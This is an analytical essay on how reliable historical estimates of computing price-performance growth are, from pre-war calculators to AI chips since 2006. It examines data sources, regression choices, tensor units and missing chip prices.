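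Copies of the Median Group's GPU list downloaded before the group corrected it still contain the errors that Epoch AI found. A merged list should therefore record the source of each row's figures and the date the compiler copied them. These details are difficult to trace later. AI Impacts' *Computing hardware performance data collections* notes that the pages with Moravec's and McCallum's data would not load and that links to Muehlhauser and Rieber's appeared broken.

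### Leaving out each source in turn

A good final test is to refit the trend several times, leaving out a different compiler's data each time. If one omission changes the growth rate a lot, the result depends on that compiler. The analyst should remove lists that share data as a group, because removing only Nordhaus's list leaves much of the same Moravec data in Koh and Magee's.

The average of the three MIPS estimates passes this test. Leaving out any one estimate gives an average rate between 0.184 and 0.191. Leaving out both estimates derived from Moravec's list leaves only Sandberg and Bostrom's rate of 0.179, which raises the time for a tenfold improvement from 5.4 years to 5.6.

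Growth rates for shorter periods can be much more sensitive to a single error. For 1964 to 1979, McCallum's list has 44 machines with a price and a speed based on Knight's formula, ratings relative to IBM mainframes, or ratings relative to DEC's own computers. The speed listed for one of them, the IBM 1130 of 1965, is almost certainly wrong, probably because of a thousandfold error in the units. It is 30 instructions per second, less than half that of the IBM 1620 from 1959. Including the IBM 1130 would raise the growth rate from 0.068 to 0.091.

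The next table gives the growth rate for the other 43, with prices adjusted for consumer inflation.

| Machines in the fit | Number | One line for all | Separate intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three sources | 43 | 0.068 | 0.046 |
| Without Knight's ratings | 32 | 0.009 | 0.039 |
| Without ratings relative to IBM | 24 | 0.131 | 0.042 |
| Without ratings relative to DEC | 30 | 0.052 | 0.055 |

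Fitting one line to all machines gives a tenfold time of 8 to 112 years, depending on which source is left out. Using separate intercepts narrows that range to 18 to 26 years, but the growth rate has a standard error of 0.024, which makes it barely distinguishable from zero.

The separate intercepts may also remove real progress from the trend. DEC's intercept is about nine times as high as the other two, and the list has no machines with DEC-relative ratings before 1971. Either those ratings were too high, or cheap minicomputers gave buyers much more performance for their money.

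Lias rated 18 of the 19 machines in the IBM-relative group and four of the 13 in the DEC group, which helps to separate the two explanations. Measured against his ratings, the DEC-relative ratings are about 1.7 times as high as the IBM-relative ones. That leaves a factor of about five to attribute to minicomputers really being better value.

Putting all three groups on Lias's scale and fitting one line gives a growth rate of 0.077, or tenfold every 13 years. But the rate still ranges from 0.016 to 0.127 depending on which group is left out. Most of this instability therefore comes from the mix of mainframes and minicomputers, and correcting the compilers' ratings cannot remove it.

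## What the early records show about acceleration

The long lists of computers all show faster progress after the Second World War than before it. They differ on how much progress there was before the war and whether the pace kept rising afterwards. Few machines from before 1940 have both a recorded speed and a recorded price, so a handful of entries can change the answers.

### Conflicting figures for growth before 1940

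Moravec gives a thousandfold gain in speed from 1900 to 1940, or 0.075 orders of magnitude a year. He compares the calculators of 1940 with hand calculation and leaves out what they cost, so this is not a gain in price-performance. His millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980 is in the computation available at a given cost, so the two figures should not be plotted as a single trend. Nordhaus gives a lower figure even for speed, putting the best pre-war machines at 10 to 100 times the speed of hand calculation.

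The data that Muehlhauser and Rieber extended for MIRI measure price-performance in MIPS per inflation-adjusted dollar. AI Impacts read a gain of 2.4 orders of magnitude from their chart over the 48 years before the 1940s, or tenfold every 20 years. The early part of this series contains only record-setting machines.

Nordhaus estimates the trend from all his machines, using the hourly cost of a unit of computing speed, including operating costs. In his 2007 paper, this cost falls by 0.6 percent a year before 1945, with a standard error of 1.0 percentage points. In his 2002 draft, it rises by 1.5 percent a year before 1940, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points.

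| Source | Quantity | Growth, orders of magnitude per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Speed, compared with hand calculation | 0.075 | – |
| MIRI, read by AI Impacts | MIPS per dollar, record-setters | 0.050 | – |
| Nordhaus, 2007 | Speed per dollar of hourly cost, all machines | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Nordhaus, 2002 draft | The same | −0.007 | 0.005 |

The different definitions explain only part of the gap. The Nordhaus draft lists the cost of every machine, which is enough to calculate a running best. In 1892 the best value on the list was the Odhner calculator of 1874. The Adding Tabulator of 1907 was four times better, and nothing beat it until the Atanasoff–Berry Computer of 1942. That is a gain of 0.6 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 in MIRI's series. Excluding operating costs makes the gain fivefold, or 0.7 orders of magnitude.

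The measured gain depends heavily on the end date and almost as heavily on a single tabulator. Extending the draft's running best from 1939 to 1943, the year of Colossus, raises the gain from 0.6 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, and someone reading a chart could easily include a few wartime machines by accident. Without the 1907 tabulator, the prewar gain shrinks from a factor of 4 to a factor of 1.5.

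### Whether calculation became cheaper at all

The draft has 20 entries from before 1940, including the one for the clerk. A straight line fitted to them shows costs rising, but the rise depends on where the figures come from.

| Entries in the fit | Number | Change in cost, percent a year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | +2.3 | 1.4 |
| Without the six speeds taken from Moravec | 14 | +0.9 | 1.1 |
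| Also without the Zuse Z1 and Bell Labs Model I | 12 | −0.7 | 1.1 |

(Nordhaus's own figure of +1.5 differs because his line also has to meet the data from after 1940.)

Five of the six speeds from Moravec are for machines from 1911 to 1929, and the median cost of computing on those five is 14 times the median for the three machines from 1919 to 1935 that Nordhaus and Weese rated themselves. Some of that gap may be real, since the lists contain different models, but its size looks more like a systematic difference between the compilers' ratings, and it falls late enough in the period to tilt the whole line upwards. The Zuse Z1 and the Bell Labs Model I were one-off projects from 1938 and 1939, so their costs are weak evidence of what an office paid for arithmetic. None of the three slopes differs significantly from zero.

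Whether calculation became cheaper between 1900 and 1940 also depends on whether its cost is measured against prices or wages. In the draft's comparison of representative machines, the cost rose 23 percent relative to other prices but fell 41 percent relative to wages. The operator's pay, which made up most of the cost, rose faster than prices.

The Burroughs Model 9 of 1905 and the Marchant Model M of 1935, for example, both add 0.3 numbers per second in the draft, and the machines themselves cost about the same per unit of computing. But the Marchant's total cost per unit of computing is 2.6 times as high, mainly because the hourly operating cost doubled in real terms. The other reason is that Nordhaus rated the Marchant on addition alone but used a version of Moravec's formula for the Burroughs, which makes the Burroughs 46 percent more powerful at the same adding speed.

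### What a threefold error does

If a growth rate comes from one machine at each end of a period of T years, a threefold error in either machine, as large as the widest disagreements Nordhaus found between early estimates, changes the logarithmic rate by

ln 3 / T = 1.099 / T

An error that changes the annual rate by 2.2 percentage points over 50 years changes it by only 0.7 points over the 156 years from 1850 to 2006. With an error of that size, Nordhaus's pre-war price decline of 0.6 percent a year could be a decline of 2.8 percent or a rise of 1.6 percent. His long-run decline of 19.1 percent a year would become 18.4 or 19.8 percent.

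A line fitted to many machines is less sensitive to cost errors, but still too sensitive to make the pre-war rate reliable. In the fit to the draft's 20 entries, a threefold error in the cost of the Scheutz difference engine of 1857 changes the slope by 0.6 percentage points, as much as the entire decline in the 2007 paper. If all 20 costs were typically off by a factor of three in random directions, these errors alone would give the slope a standard error of 1.1 percentage points.

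The slope through the 20 entries depends even on the date given to hand calculation by clerks. The draft places it in 1890, while the 2007 paper starts with it in 1850. Neither date is wrong, because clerks were available in both years. Moving the entry to 1850 without changing its cost lowers the slope from +2.3 to +1.6 percent a year.

### Nordhaus's regression

To find out when progress sped up, Nordhaus fitted a line that can change slope every ten years from 1945 on. The model, a linear spline, is

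ln(cost) = c + b₀ × year + b₁ × (years since 1945) + b₂ × (years since 1955) + …

Each "years since" term is zero until its date and then rises by one a year. Its coefficient is therefore the change in slope at that date. The slope in any decade is the sum of the coefficients up to that point. For 1945 to 1955, the slope is −0.006 − 0.445 = −0.451, a logarithmic fall of 45.1 percent a year. The fit uses 235 machines.

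| Slope changes in | Coefficient | Standard error | Growth in price-performance until the next date, orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before 1945) | −0.006 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| 1945 | −0.445 | 0.065 | 0.196 |
| 1955 | +0.026 | 0.108 | 0.185 |
| 1965 | +0.062 | 0.098 | 0.158 |
| 1975 | +0.147 | 0.078 | 0.094 |
| 1985 | −0.527 | 0.083 | 0.323 |
| 1995 | +0.135 | 0.114 | 0.264 |

Only the changes in 1945 and 1985 are clearly larger than chance would produce, and both are accelerations. The slowdown in 1975 is borderline, at 1.9 standard errors. The regression suggests two accelerations with a slower stretch between them, rather than a pace that rises a little every decade.

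Nordhaus also looked for the most likely date of the wartime break using a Chow test, which checks whether the data before and after a date follow different trend lines. The best fit was 1944, but neighbouring years fitted almost as well. His 2002 draft had put the break at 1940.

No plausible error in the early records would eliminate this acceleration, since growth from 1945 to 1955 was four times as fast as even MIRI's pre-war rate of 0.050. But the size of the acceleration is very uncertain, because the ratio is about 75 with Nordhaus's pre-war rate and undefined with a pre-war rate of zero.

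### A bend or a jump in the 1940s

The 14 machines that the Nordhaus draft lists for the 1940s suggest that the cost of computing dropped suddenly, rather than just starting to fall faster. Seven of the machines used electromechanical relays and seven used vacuum tubes. The same amount of computing cost about 190 times as much on the median relay machine as on the median electronic one. Relay computing also showed little sign of getting cheaper, since it cost as much on the Bell Labs Model V of 1947 as on the Model I of 1939.

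A continuous trend line can change slope but cannot jump, so it has to represent the switch to electronic machines as steep growth. The switch accounted for 2.3 orders of magnitude, more than the 2.0 in the 2007 regression for the whole decade after 1945. Growth among electronic machines alone seems to have been slower. The average cost fell about tenfold in the eight years between the draft's five machines dated 1946 to 1949 and its eight dated 1955 to 1957. That is 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.196 in the regression. The standard error is about 0.045, so the difference could be due to chance, and 13 machines are too few to show whether the 1940s brought a permanently faster pace, a single large jump, or (most likely) some of each.

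### The slow 1970s

Nordhaus writes that progress was slow only in the 1970s, but the slow period in his regression is 1975 to 1985. His decade medians show a longer and milder slowdown. Price-performance grew by 0.135 orders of magnitude a year from the 1960s median to the 1970s median, and by 0.125 from the 1970s to the 1980s. The draft, which uses breaks at 1960, 1970 and 1980, shows slow growth from 1960 to 1980, at 0.115 orders of magnitude a year in the first decade and 0.110 in the second.

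The three calculations agree much more closely on the total gain. From 1965 to 1985, the gain is 2.5 orders of magnitude in the 2007 regression and 2.8 in the draft. The gain between the medians of the 1960s and the 1980s is 2.9 orders of magnitude. The data cannot show which of those years were slow, because moving the break dates by five years moves the slowdown.

A change in the kind of computer on the list probably contributed. Between the 1970s and the 1980s, the median speed only doubled and the median memory halved, which is implausible as a record of technological progress but would make sense if the typical entry changed from a mainframe to a personal computer.

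The slope estimates on either side of a break are also linked. If the fitted level in 1985 is too low, growth looks too slow in the decade before and too fast in the decade after. But the level would have to be wrong by a factor of 14 for both decades to have the same growth rate. An error that large is unlikely with so many machines dating from around 1985, so the acceleration of the 1980s is probably real. It also appears in Sandberg and Bostrom's partly overlapping data.

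### A curve that may bend

Without choosing periods in advance, Nagy and colleagues tested whether growth was constant. They used six series of record-setters from Koh and Magee, covering storage, data transmission and computing speed, each measured with and without cost. Five of the six begin in the nineteenth century. The computing series run from mechanical calculators to personal computers and supercomputers, and prices are in 2004 dollars.

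Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines on a logarithmic scale. But the trends were not straight, and neighbouring errors were not independent. Nagy and colleagues therefore fitted

ln y = (1/λ) × ln[1 + λ(α + βt)] + error

where y is performance, t is the date, and λ (lambda) sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes the straight line α + βt. If λ is negative, the curve bends upwards, and if it is positive, growth slows down.

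The slope of this curve is β / [1 + λ(α + βt)], so the doubling time at any date is

0.693 × [1 + λ(α + βt)] / β

This is a straight line in t with a slope of 0.693 × λ. With λ = −0.05, for example, the doubling time shortens by 0.035 years every year, or 3.5 years in a century. Eventually the doubling time reaches zero and performance becomes infinite. Nagy and colleagues point out that such a singularity is physically impossible, so the trend must break down before then. The estimated dates of these singularities were too uncertain to mean much.

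They assumed that the errors in records d years apart have a correlation of exp(−d/ρ). If ρ is ten years, the correlation is 0.90 for records one year apart and 0.37 for records ten years apart. This matters for the test because a long run of machines above the trend line can occur either because the trend bends or because one good design influenced its successors. If they had treated the errors as independent, they would have attributed the whole run to a bend.

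Even with correlated errors, λ was significantly below zero in all six series. The series are not independent evidence, though, because those for speed and speed per dollar cover many of the same machines. Koh and Magee's list and Kurzweil's *Exponential Growth of Computing* chart also draw on Moravec's data, so the best-known upward-bending curves share many of their pre-war points.

The steep start of a running best would hide an acceleration, while improving coverage would exaggerate one.

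Nagy and colleagues also offer a theory of why the curve might have this shape. They assume that an innovation needs many separate steps and is complete only when the slowest step is. Its date is therefore the latest of many random dates, and extreme value theory allows three types of distribution for such a maximum. They also assume that the cost of a technology depends only on the probability F that the innovation has happened by a given date, and that the costs of independent technologies add up. Since independent probabilities multiply, only a logarithm turns them into a sum, so cost is −ln F and performance is −1/ln F. The three distributions give growth that accelerates, stays constant or slows down. The theory connects the formula to a possible mechanism, but it is not evidence for acceleration because it allows all three outcomes.

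### Smooth acceleration or one break

A rejected straight line does not have to mean a smooth curve. Nagy and colleagues compared four shapes:

- a straight line, with four parameters including two for the errors
- the power curve above, with five
- Kurzweil's double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, also with five
- two straight lines that meet at a date chosen by the fit, with six

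More parameters always allow a closer fit, so they used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each one:

BIC = ln(number of records) × parameters − 2 × ln(likelihood)

A lower score is better. With 30 records, each additional parameter adds 3.4 points to the score. Two straight lines would therefore match the power curve's score only if they made the data about 5.5 times as likely as the curve does.

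The two straight lines scored better than the power curve in five of the six series, all except transmission speed without cost. The double exponential scored worse than the power curve in four. But the differences were too small to rank the shapes, and Nagy and colleagues concluded that neither the power curve nor the two straight lines could be rejected in favour of the other. The fitted curves lie close together over the years with data and separate only when extended into the future, so the choice between them matters for forecasting.

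Nagy and colleagues distrust the single-break model for forecasting because a trend that has changed once may change again. They also decline to treat their estimated break dates as technological revolutions, whereas Nordhaus does treat the 1940s as one. The relay and vacuum-tube machines support Nordhaus, at least for computing, because they mark a known change of hardware at the right time.

Not everyone accepts that growth accelerated. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) treats long series of record-setters as evidence for constant yearly improvement, and cites both Koh and Magee and Nordhaus's 2007 paper in support. Nordhaus's paper is an odd choice because one of its three main results is a major break in the trend. A constant rate may still describe the decades since the Second World War reasonably well.

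### Choosing the periods after seeing the data

Steve Jurvetson warned Nagy and colleagues that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". Published accounts of early computing support this. In *What Next?* (1999), the computer scientist Jim Gray divides the record into three overlapping periods, with price-performance doubling every 7 years from 1890 to 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year since 1985. Growth in the first period is steady for all 70 years, unaffected by the war.

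Seventy years at that pace is ten doublings, or a gain of about 1,000 times. Nordhaus's regression gives almost the same gain for 1890 to 1960, but 95 percent of it (on a logarithmic scale) falls in the 15 years after 1945 rather than being spread evenly over the period.

Nagy and colleagues had a computer pick the break date, which removes human judgment but still involves searching over many dates. Suppose growth is really constant and an analyst tests ten possible break dates, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Tests at neighbouring dates are strongly related, so the true figure is lower, but it is still above 5 percent. Nagy and colleagues used a likelihood ratio test to show that two lines fit better than one. The standard version of that test treats the break date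 as an ordinary parameter, which somewhat overstates the evidence for a break. This hardly matters for the 1940s, because Nordhaus's change of slope is almost seven times its standard error, but it could matter a good deal for the borderline slowdown of 1975.

### What happened to the curve after 2005

Koh and Magee published their list in 2006, at the end of the fastest twenty years on record. The pace did not keep rising after that. Processor clock speeds had stopped growing exponentially in 2004, as MIRI notes, although the number of transistors per chip kept rising. Progress in storage also slowed. Hard-drive prices rose after floods closed factories in Thailand in October 2011, and they were still comparatively flat when Muehlhauser and Rieber wrote in 2014. For processors, Coyle and Hampton's rates are only 0.090 orders of magnitude a year for 2005 to 2015 and 0.014 for 2015 to 2022.

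Those two rates reverse the post-war trend in the growth rate. A line through the six post-war rates in Nordhaus's regression rises by 0.020 orders of magnitude a year per decade, with a standard error of 0.019. Adding the two later rates turns this rise into a fall of 0.014 per decade, with a standard error of 0.016. Using Epoch AI's rate of 0.122 for GPUs instead makes the change almost zero. So there is no clear evidence of steady acceleration within the electronic era, and the case for a smoothly bending curve depends heavily on the contrast with the years before the war.

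Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, writes that the doubling time fell from two years to one year over three decades. If it had kept falling linearly, as the power curve requires, it would have been two months in 2022 and would reach zero in 2027. The gain from 2000 to 2022 would have been 15 orders of magnitude, whereas Coyle and Hampton's rates add up to 2.0 orders of magnitude over the same period.

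A double exponential curves upward more gently and is harder to rule out. The forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* extends Kurzweil's chart to a graphics card from 2023 and finds that the card still fits the curve, with a doubling time of 0.93 years. The formula is, by the post's own account, an eyeballed fit to Kurzweil's curve. It projects roughly a thousandfold gain by 2030, compared with about tenfold under ordinary exponential growth. A doubling time of 0.93 years would raise price-performance more than ninefold in three years, whereas Epoch AI's estimate of 49 percent a year for spending on AI chips since 2023 gives 3.3-fold.

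The card in that post, an AMD RX 7600, fits a different forecast fairly well. In 2002 the Nordhaus draft projected that, if performance per dollar grew at a constant 80 percent a year, 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second would cost around $2,000 by 2025. That growth rate implies a price of about $6,500 in 2023. The card cost $270 and had a peak speed of 21.4 trillion operations per second, so reaching 10¹⁵ would have taken about 47 cards and cost about $12,600, roughly twice what the draft had projected 21 years earlier.

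The implied growth rate since 2002 is 0.24 orders of magnitude a year, twice Epoch AI's rate for GPUs. Over 21 years the difference comes to 2.5 orders of magnitude. Some of this difference arises because the graphics card's figure is a theoretical peak and excludes the rest of the computer, but much of it must come from switching from PC processors to graphics chips. The relay and vacuum-tube machines of the 1940s show a similar pattern, with a large gain from changing the type of hardware and slower growth within each type.

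## AI chips since 2006: many specifications, few prices

Nearly every AI chip has a published speed, but many of the most important ones have no published price. Nvidia's datasheets list the peak speeds of its datacenter GPUs, which it builds for servers. Nvidia usually announces no retail price for the best of these GPUs, because most buyers are companies and distributors that negotiate bulk deals, sometimes for customised versions.

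### Launch prices that nobody announced

Del Sozzo and colleagues found release prices for only 68 of the 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs in their list, so they left the other 34 out of every calculation per dollar. They took the prices from the hardware databases TechPowerUp and VideoCardz and from other collections, including Epoch AI's. They call the launch price of such a chip "more of a theoretical economic notion" than an official figure.

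For the 68 chips, speed per dollar grew 40.8 percent a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 31.3 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. The precision of the first rate follows from the number of chips and from R², the share of the variation in the logarithms that the fitted line explains:

standard error = growth rate × √[(1 − R²) / (R² × (n − 2))]

With an R² of 0.90 and n = 68, the growth rate of 0.149 orders of magnitude a year has a standard error of 0.006, which gives a 90 percent interval of about 38 to 44 percent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues use robust standard errors, which can differ slightly from this estimate. The 32-bit fit is looser among the top chips of each year and is probably somewhat looser here too, which would put its interval at roughly 28 to 35 percent.

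Release prices rose an estimated 14.8 percent a year, and the same formula gives a range of 12 to 18 percent. A chip's release date is a much better guide to its speed than to its price, since a trend line explains 91 percent of the variation in 16-bit speed but only 54 percent of the variation in price.

These intervals don't allow for discounts. If large buyers paid the list price in 2007 and 30 percent less in 2025, with the discount growing steadily in between, true price-performance grew 0.009 orders of magnitude a year faster than the fitted line. The 16-bit rate would then be about 44 percent instead of 41. Adjusting the nominal prices for US consumer inflation would add another 3 or 4 percentage points to each rate.

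### Tensor units and number formats

Del Sozzo and colleagues compare their rates with Epoch AI's, which are 30 percent a year for both 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. The 32-bit rates nearly agree, but Epoch AI's 16-bit rate lies well outside Del Sozzo and colleagues' interval. Much of the 16-bit difference comes from tensor units, which are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once.

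Nvidia introduced tensor units in 2017. In each clock cycle, the first version could multiply two 4-by-4 grids of 16-bit numbers and add a third grid, which takes 64 multiply-adds. An ordinary core does one per cycle. Nvidia extended the units to 32-bit arithmetic in 2020, although the format they use, TF32, has only 19 bits.

Epoch AI fits separate trends to ordinary and tensor speeds. Del Sozzo and colleagues fit one line through the fastest speed each chip offers, so their 16-bit series switches from ordinary cores to tensor units in 2017. Before 2016, the series uses 32-bit speeds because Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware. They estimate that 16-bit hardware and tensor units together increased speeds roughly tenfold.

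A single jump like this raises the fitted growth rate for the whole period. If the chips' dates are evenly spread over T years and the jump comes after a fraction s of them, the covariance of the jump with the date is s(1 − s) × jump × T/2, and the variance of the dates is T²/12. Dividing one by the other gives

increase in the growth rate = 6 × s × (1 − s) × jump / T

A jump of one order of magnitude in 2017 would raise the trend fitted to data from 2007 to 2025 by 0.082 orders of magnitude a year. For 16-bit speed, Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate growth of 62 percent a year and Epoch AI estimates 36 percent, a gap of 0.077 orders of magnitude a year. The jump alone could therefore account for the whole gap.

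Tensor units explain less of the gap between the two estimates for 32-bit arithmetic. Those estimates put speed growth at 51 and 28 percent a year, a difference of 0.073 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) finds that tensor units make 32-bit arithmetic about five times as fast on average. A fivefold jump in 2020 would add 0.047 orders of magnitude a year to the estimated growth. The rest of the gap probably comes from the choice of chips.

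Whether to include the jump depends on the question. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that ordinary cores and tensor units compete for the same space on the chip, so a fair measure has to count both. That is right for comparing how much matrix arithmetic a dollar bought in 2007 and in 2025. But a forecaster who extends their 16-bit trend line assumes that jumps of this size will keep coming, like someone in 1950 who extended a trend that included the switch from relays to vacuum tubes. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that their trends will continue at the same rates.

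Mixing number formats raises the rate further. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has compared the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. That is a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138 percent a year. The B200 performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a 118-fold gain over the P100, or 82 percent a year. The remaining factor of nine comes from shorter numbers and from sparsity, a feature that doubles peak speed by skipping zeros when at least half the numbers are zero in a regular pattern.

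Epoch AI's 2026 estimate reduces this problem by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, for example, does about 495 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers with its tensor units, 990 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers. All three come to 15,840 trillion bit-operations per second.

### Which chips count

The two lists nearly agree on 32-bit speed per dollar partly by coincidence. In the list by Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit speed rises 51 percent a year and prices rise 15 percent. In Epoch AI's broader list of about 170 devices, speed rises 28 percent a year and speed per dollar rises 30 percent, so prices must have fallen slightly after inflation if both rates describe the same chips. Speed and price both grew faster for datacenter GPUs than for the broader range of chips, and these differences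 almost cancel when speed is divided by price.

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), a study by economists Martin Baily, David Byrne and colleagues, used TechPowerUp's data on Nvidia and AMD chips of all classes, including those for laptops and desktops. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the study measured only 32-bit speed, excluding tensor units, and found that the price per unit of speed fell by about 24 percent a year.

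If the 24 percent fall is an ordinary percentage, speed per dollar rose 32 percent a year. But Baily and colleagues also report that speed rose 23 percent a year and prices fell 1 percent, which as ordinary percentages would mean a gain of only 24 percent. If all three figures are logarithmic rates, which can be added, the gain was 27 percent. All of these gains are well below the 41 percent for 16-bit arithmetic on datacenter GPUs.

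A third comparison shows how much the result depends on the analyst's choices, even within one dataset. Epoch AI concludes from its hardware dataset that leading AI chips become 30 percent more cost-effective each year. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a study of the cost of AI-generated content, fits a trend to the datacenter GPUs in the same dataset, using their 16-bit tensor speeds, and finds that the price of a unit of speed falls 30 percent a year. That is equivalent to a 43 percent annual gain in speed per dollar, which is higher than Epoch AI's figure and close to the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for the same kind of chip and arithmetic.

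| Estimate | Chips | Speed measure | Gain per dollar, percent a year | Tenfold time, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baily and colleagues | – | 32-bit, ordinary cores | 24–32 | 8.4–10.6 |
| Epoch AI, as cited by Del Sozzo and colleagues | Up to 170 | 16-bit and 32-bit | 30 | 8.8 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 | 32-bit, fastest unit | 31 | 8.5 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 | 32-bit, ordinary cores | 39 | 7 |
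| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 | 16-bit, fastest unit | 41 | 6.7 |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?* | – | 16-bit, tensor units | 43 | 6.5 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 | Bit-operations | 49 | 5.8 |

Del Sozzo and colleagues took some of their prices from Epoch AI, and Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) is a chart of Epoch AI's dataset, so neither is a fully independent check on that dataset.

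Most of the fits also give every model the same weight. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise Epoch AI for giving a great deal of weight to rarely used chips, but their own list has the same weakness. It includes the A800 and H800, which Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules, and little-known models such as the PG506-232. Each priced model counts as much as the A100, however few Nvidia sold.

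### When missing prices bias a trend

Missing prices always widen the error bars. As with lists that favour famous machines, they bias the growth rate only if the difference between the recorded chips and the rest changes over time. Let δ(t) be the average lead of the priced chips over all chips released at date t, in the logarithm of price-performance. Then

expected growth rate among priced chips = true growth rate + slope of δ(t)

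If the chips with known prices start with average price-performance and reach twice the average over 15 years, the estimated growth rate is too high by 0.02 orders of magnitude a year.

In 2022 Epoch AI checked whether missing prices had skewed its results. It had speeds for 1,848 GPUs but prices for only 470 of them, about a quarter. The GPUs with prices tended to be faster, perhaps because people use powerful chips more and so record their prices more often. But speed grew at almost the same rate in both groups, and Epoch AI concluded that the missing prices were no reason to discard its results.

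The same check can be applied to the rates published by Del Sozzo and colleagues. Growth in speed per dollar plus growth in price equals growth in speed, as long as all three rates describe the same chips. For the 68 priced chips, this implies that 16-bit speed grew by 0.149 + 0.060 = 0.209 orders of magnitude a year. For all 102 chips, it grew by 0.210.

Both checks cover only speed, but price-performance also depends on the missing prices. Suppose the unpriced chips cost the same as comparable priced ones at the start of the record but twice as much at the end. A third of the Nvidia datacenter GPUs have no price, so true growth would be lower by only 0.006 orders of magnitude a year, or 39 percent instead of 41. In Epoch AI's 2022 data, where three quarters of the chips have no price, growth would fall from 0.122 to 0.107 orders of magnitude a year, which is outside the published 95 percent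 interval. There is no sign that prices diverged like this, but the speeds alone can't rule it out.

Missing prices can also change which chip counts as the best. Del Sozzo and colleagues chose each year's top chip only from those with a price, and for 2023 they picked the H100 NVL. When they compared Nvidia's chips with AMD's and Intel's on speed, which didn't require prices, the top chip for 2023 was a different version of the H100.

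Some analysts estimate the missing prices instead. For its 2023 study, Epoch AI collected 47 chips common in machine learning, some of which, such as Google's TPUs, customers could only rent. For chips without a clear release price, it used Google Cloud's July 2023 rental rate and assumed that 40 percent of it was profit. For the other chips, it spread the purchase price over two years to get a comparable hourly cost. A chip bought for $30,000 then costs $1.71 an hour, the same as one that rents for $2.85. These estimates gave Epoch AI enough data to include 33 chips in the trend.

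The profit margin is a guess, and a wrong guess could bias the trend. If the true margin was 20 percent, the rented chips cost a third more than Epoch AI assumed. If they were also the newest third of the 33 chips, the jump formula implies that the estimated growth rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year is too high by about 0.013. Using rents from a single month is also a problem, because the 2023 rent of a five-year-old chip reflects competition from chips released since.

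Epoch AI had too few chips to fit trends for the number formats that matter most to AI. Seven chips had a tensor speed for 32-bit arithmetic, eight had one for 16-bit arithmetic, and ten had a speed for 8-bit integers. Epoch AI therefore measured price-performance with ordinary 32-bit speeds, and warned that this measure is biased against specialised AI chips.

### The 24 chips behind the newest estimate

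Epoch AI's dataset, last updated on 19 November 2026, lists more than 180 AI chips. It includes chips used to train notable models, chips that major cloud companies rent out for machine learning, and others clearly designed for machine learning. Many columns are empty because the information isn't available, and Epoch AI fills in some release prices from news reports and price archives.

Epoch AI's newest growth rate, 49 percent a year since 2023, uses only the 24 chips with both a price and sales figures. It starts in 2023 because earlier sales data are sparse. The estimate weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, which keeps rare models from distorting the average. But the weighting also makes the estimate depend heavily on a few products, since three lines of Nvidia chips (the H100/H200, the GB200 and the GB300) account for 74 percent of the spending in the data.

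The trend depends heavily on a few uncertain prices. Most of the chips have no official price, so Epoch AI estimates one from reported deals, executives' statements and the value of orders. If buyers paid 20 percent more for the GB300 than Epoch AI assumes, the fitted growth rate falls by 4 or 5 percentage points.

The definition of price also varies by company. Nvidia's prices include its profit margin. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own datacenters, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. As a result, the TPU v6e appears to offer 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. This difference affects comparisons between companies but barely changes the trend. Refitting the line to only the Nvidia chips listed separately in the sales table gives 48 percent a year.

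The choice of number format matters more, even though Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits. The B300, the GPU inside the GB300, does 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, but the B300's speed roughly triples. Measured in bit-operations per second, the chip is therefore 56 percent faster with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones.

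Epoch AI seems to have used the GB300's 4-bit speed. It puts the chip at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, and the 4-bit speed gives a ratio of about 180, compared with about 120 for the 8-bit speed. Using the 8-bit speed would lower the fitted growth rate from 49 to about 40 percent a year. The 49 percent rate suits a company that runs its models with 4-bit numbers, while the 40 percent rate is more relevant to training, which often needs more bits per number to keep the model accurate.

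Epoch AI's price figures also don't all include the same hardware. The 2026 estimate covers the chip on its card or module. For another comparison of leading chips, Epoch AI divides the cost of an entire Nvidia server by its eight GPUs, so the price per GPU also includes a share of the server's processors, memory and networking.

### Price rises in 2026

Epoch AI's series ends in the fourth quarter of 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete, so it has no prices for 2026. Del Sozzo and colleagues point to a shortage of memory chips, which every AI chip needs in large amounts, so there is reason to expect higher prices in 2026.

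Epoch AI gives each chip one price throughout the series, except the H100/H200, which it puts at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. If Nvidia raised the price of the GB300, for example, adding more quarters would not capture the rise unless Epoch AI also entered a new price.

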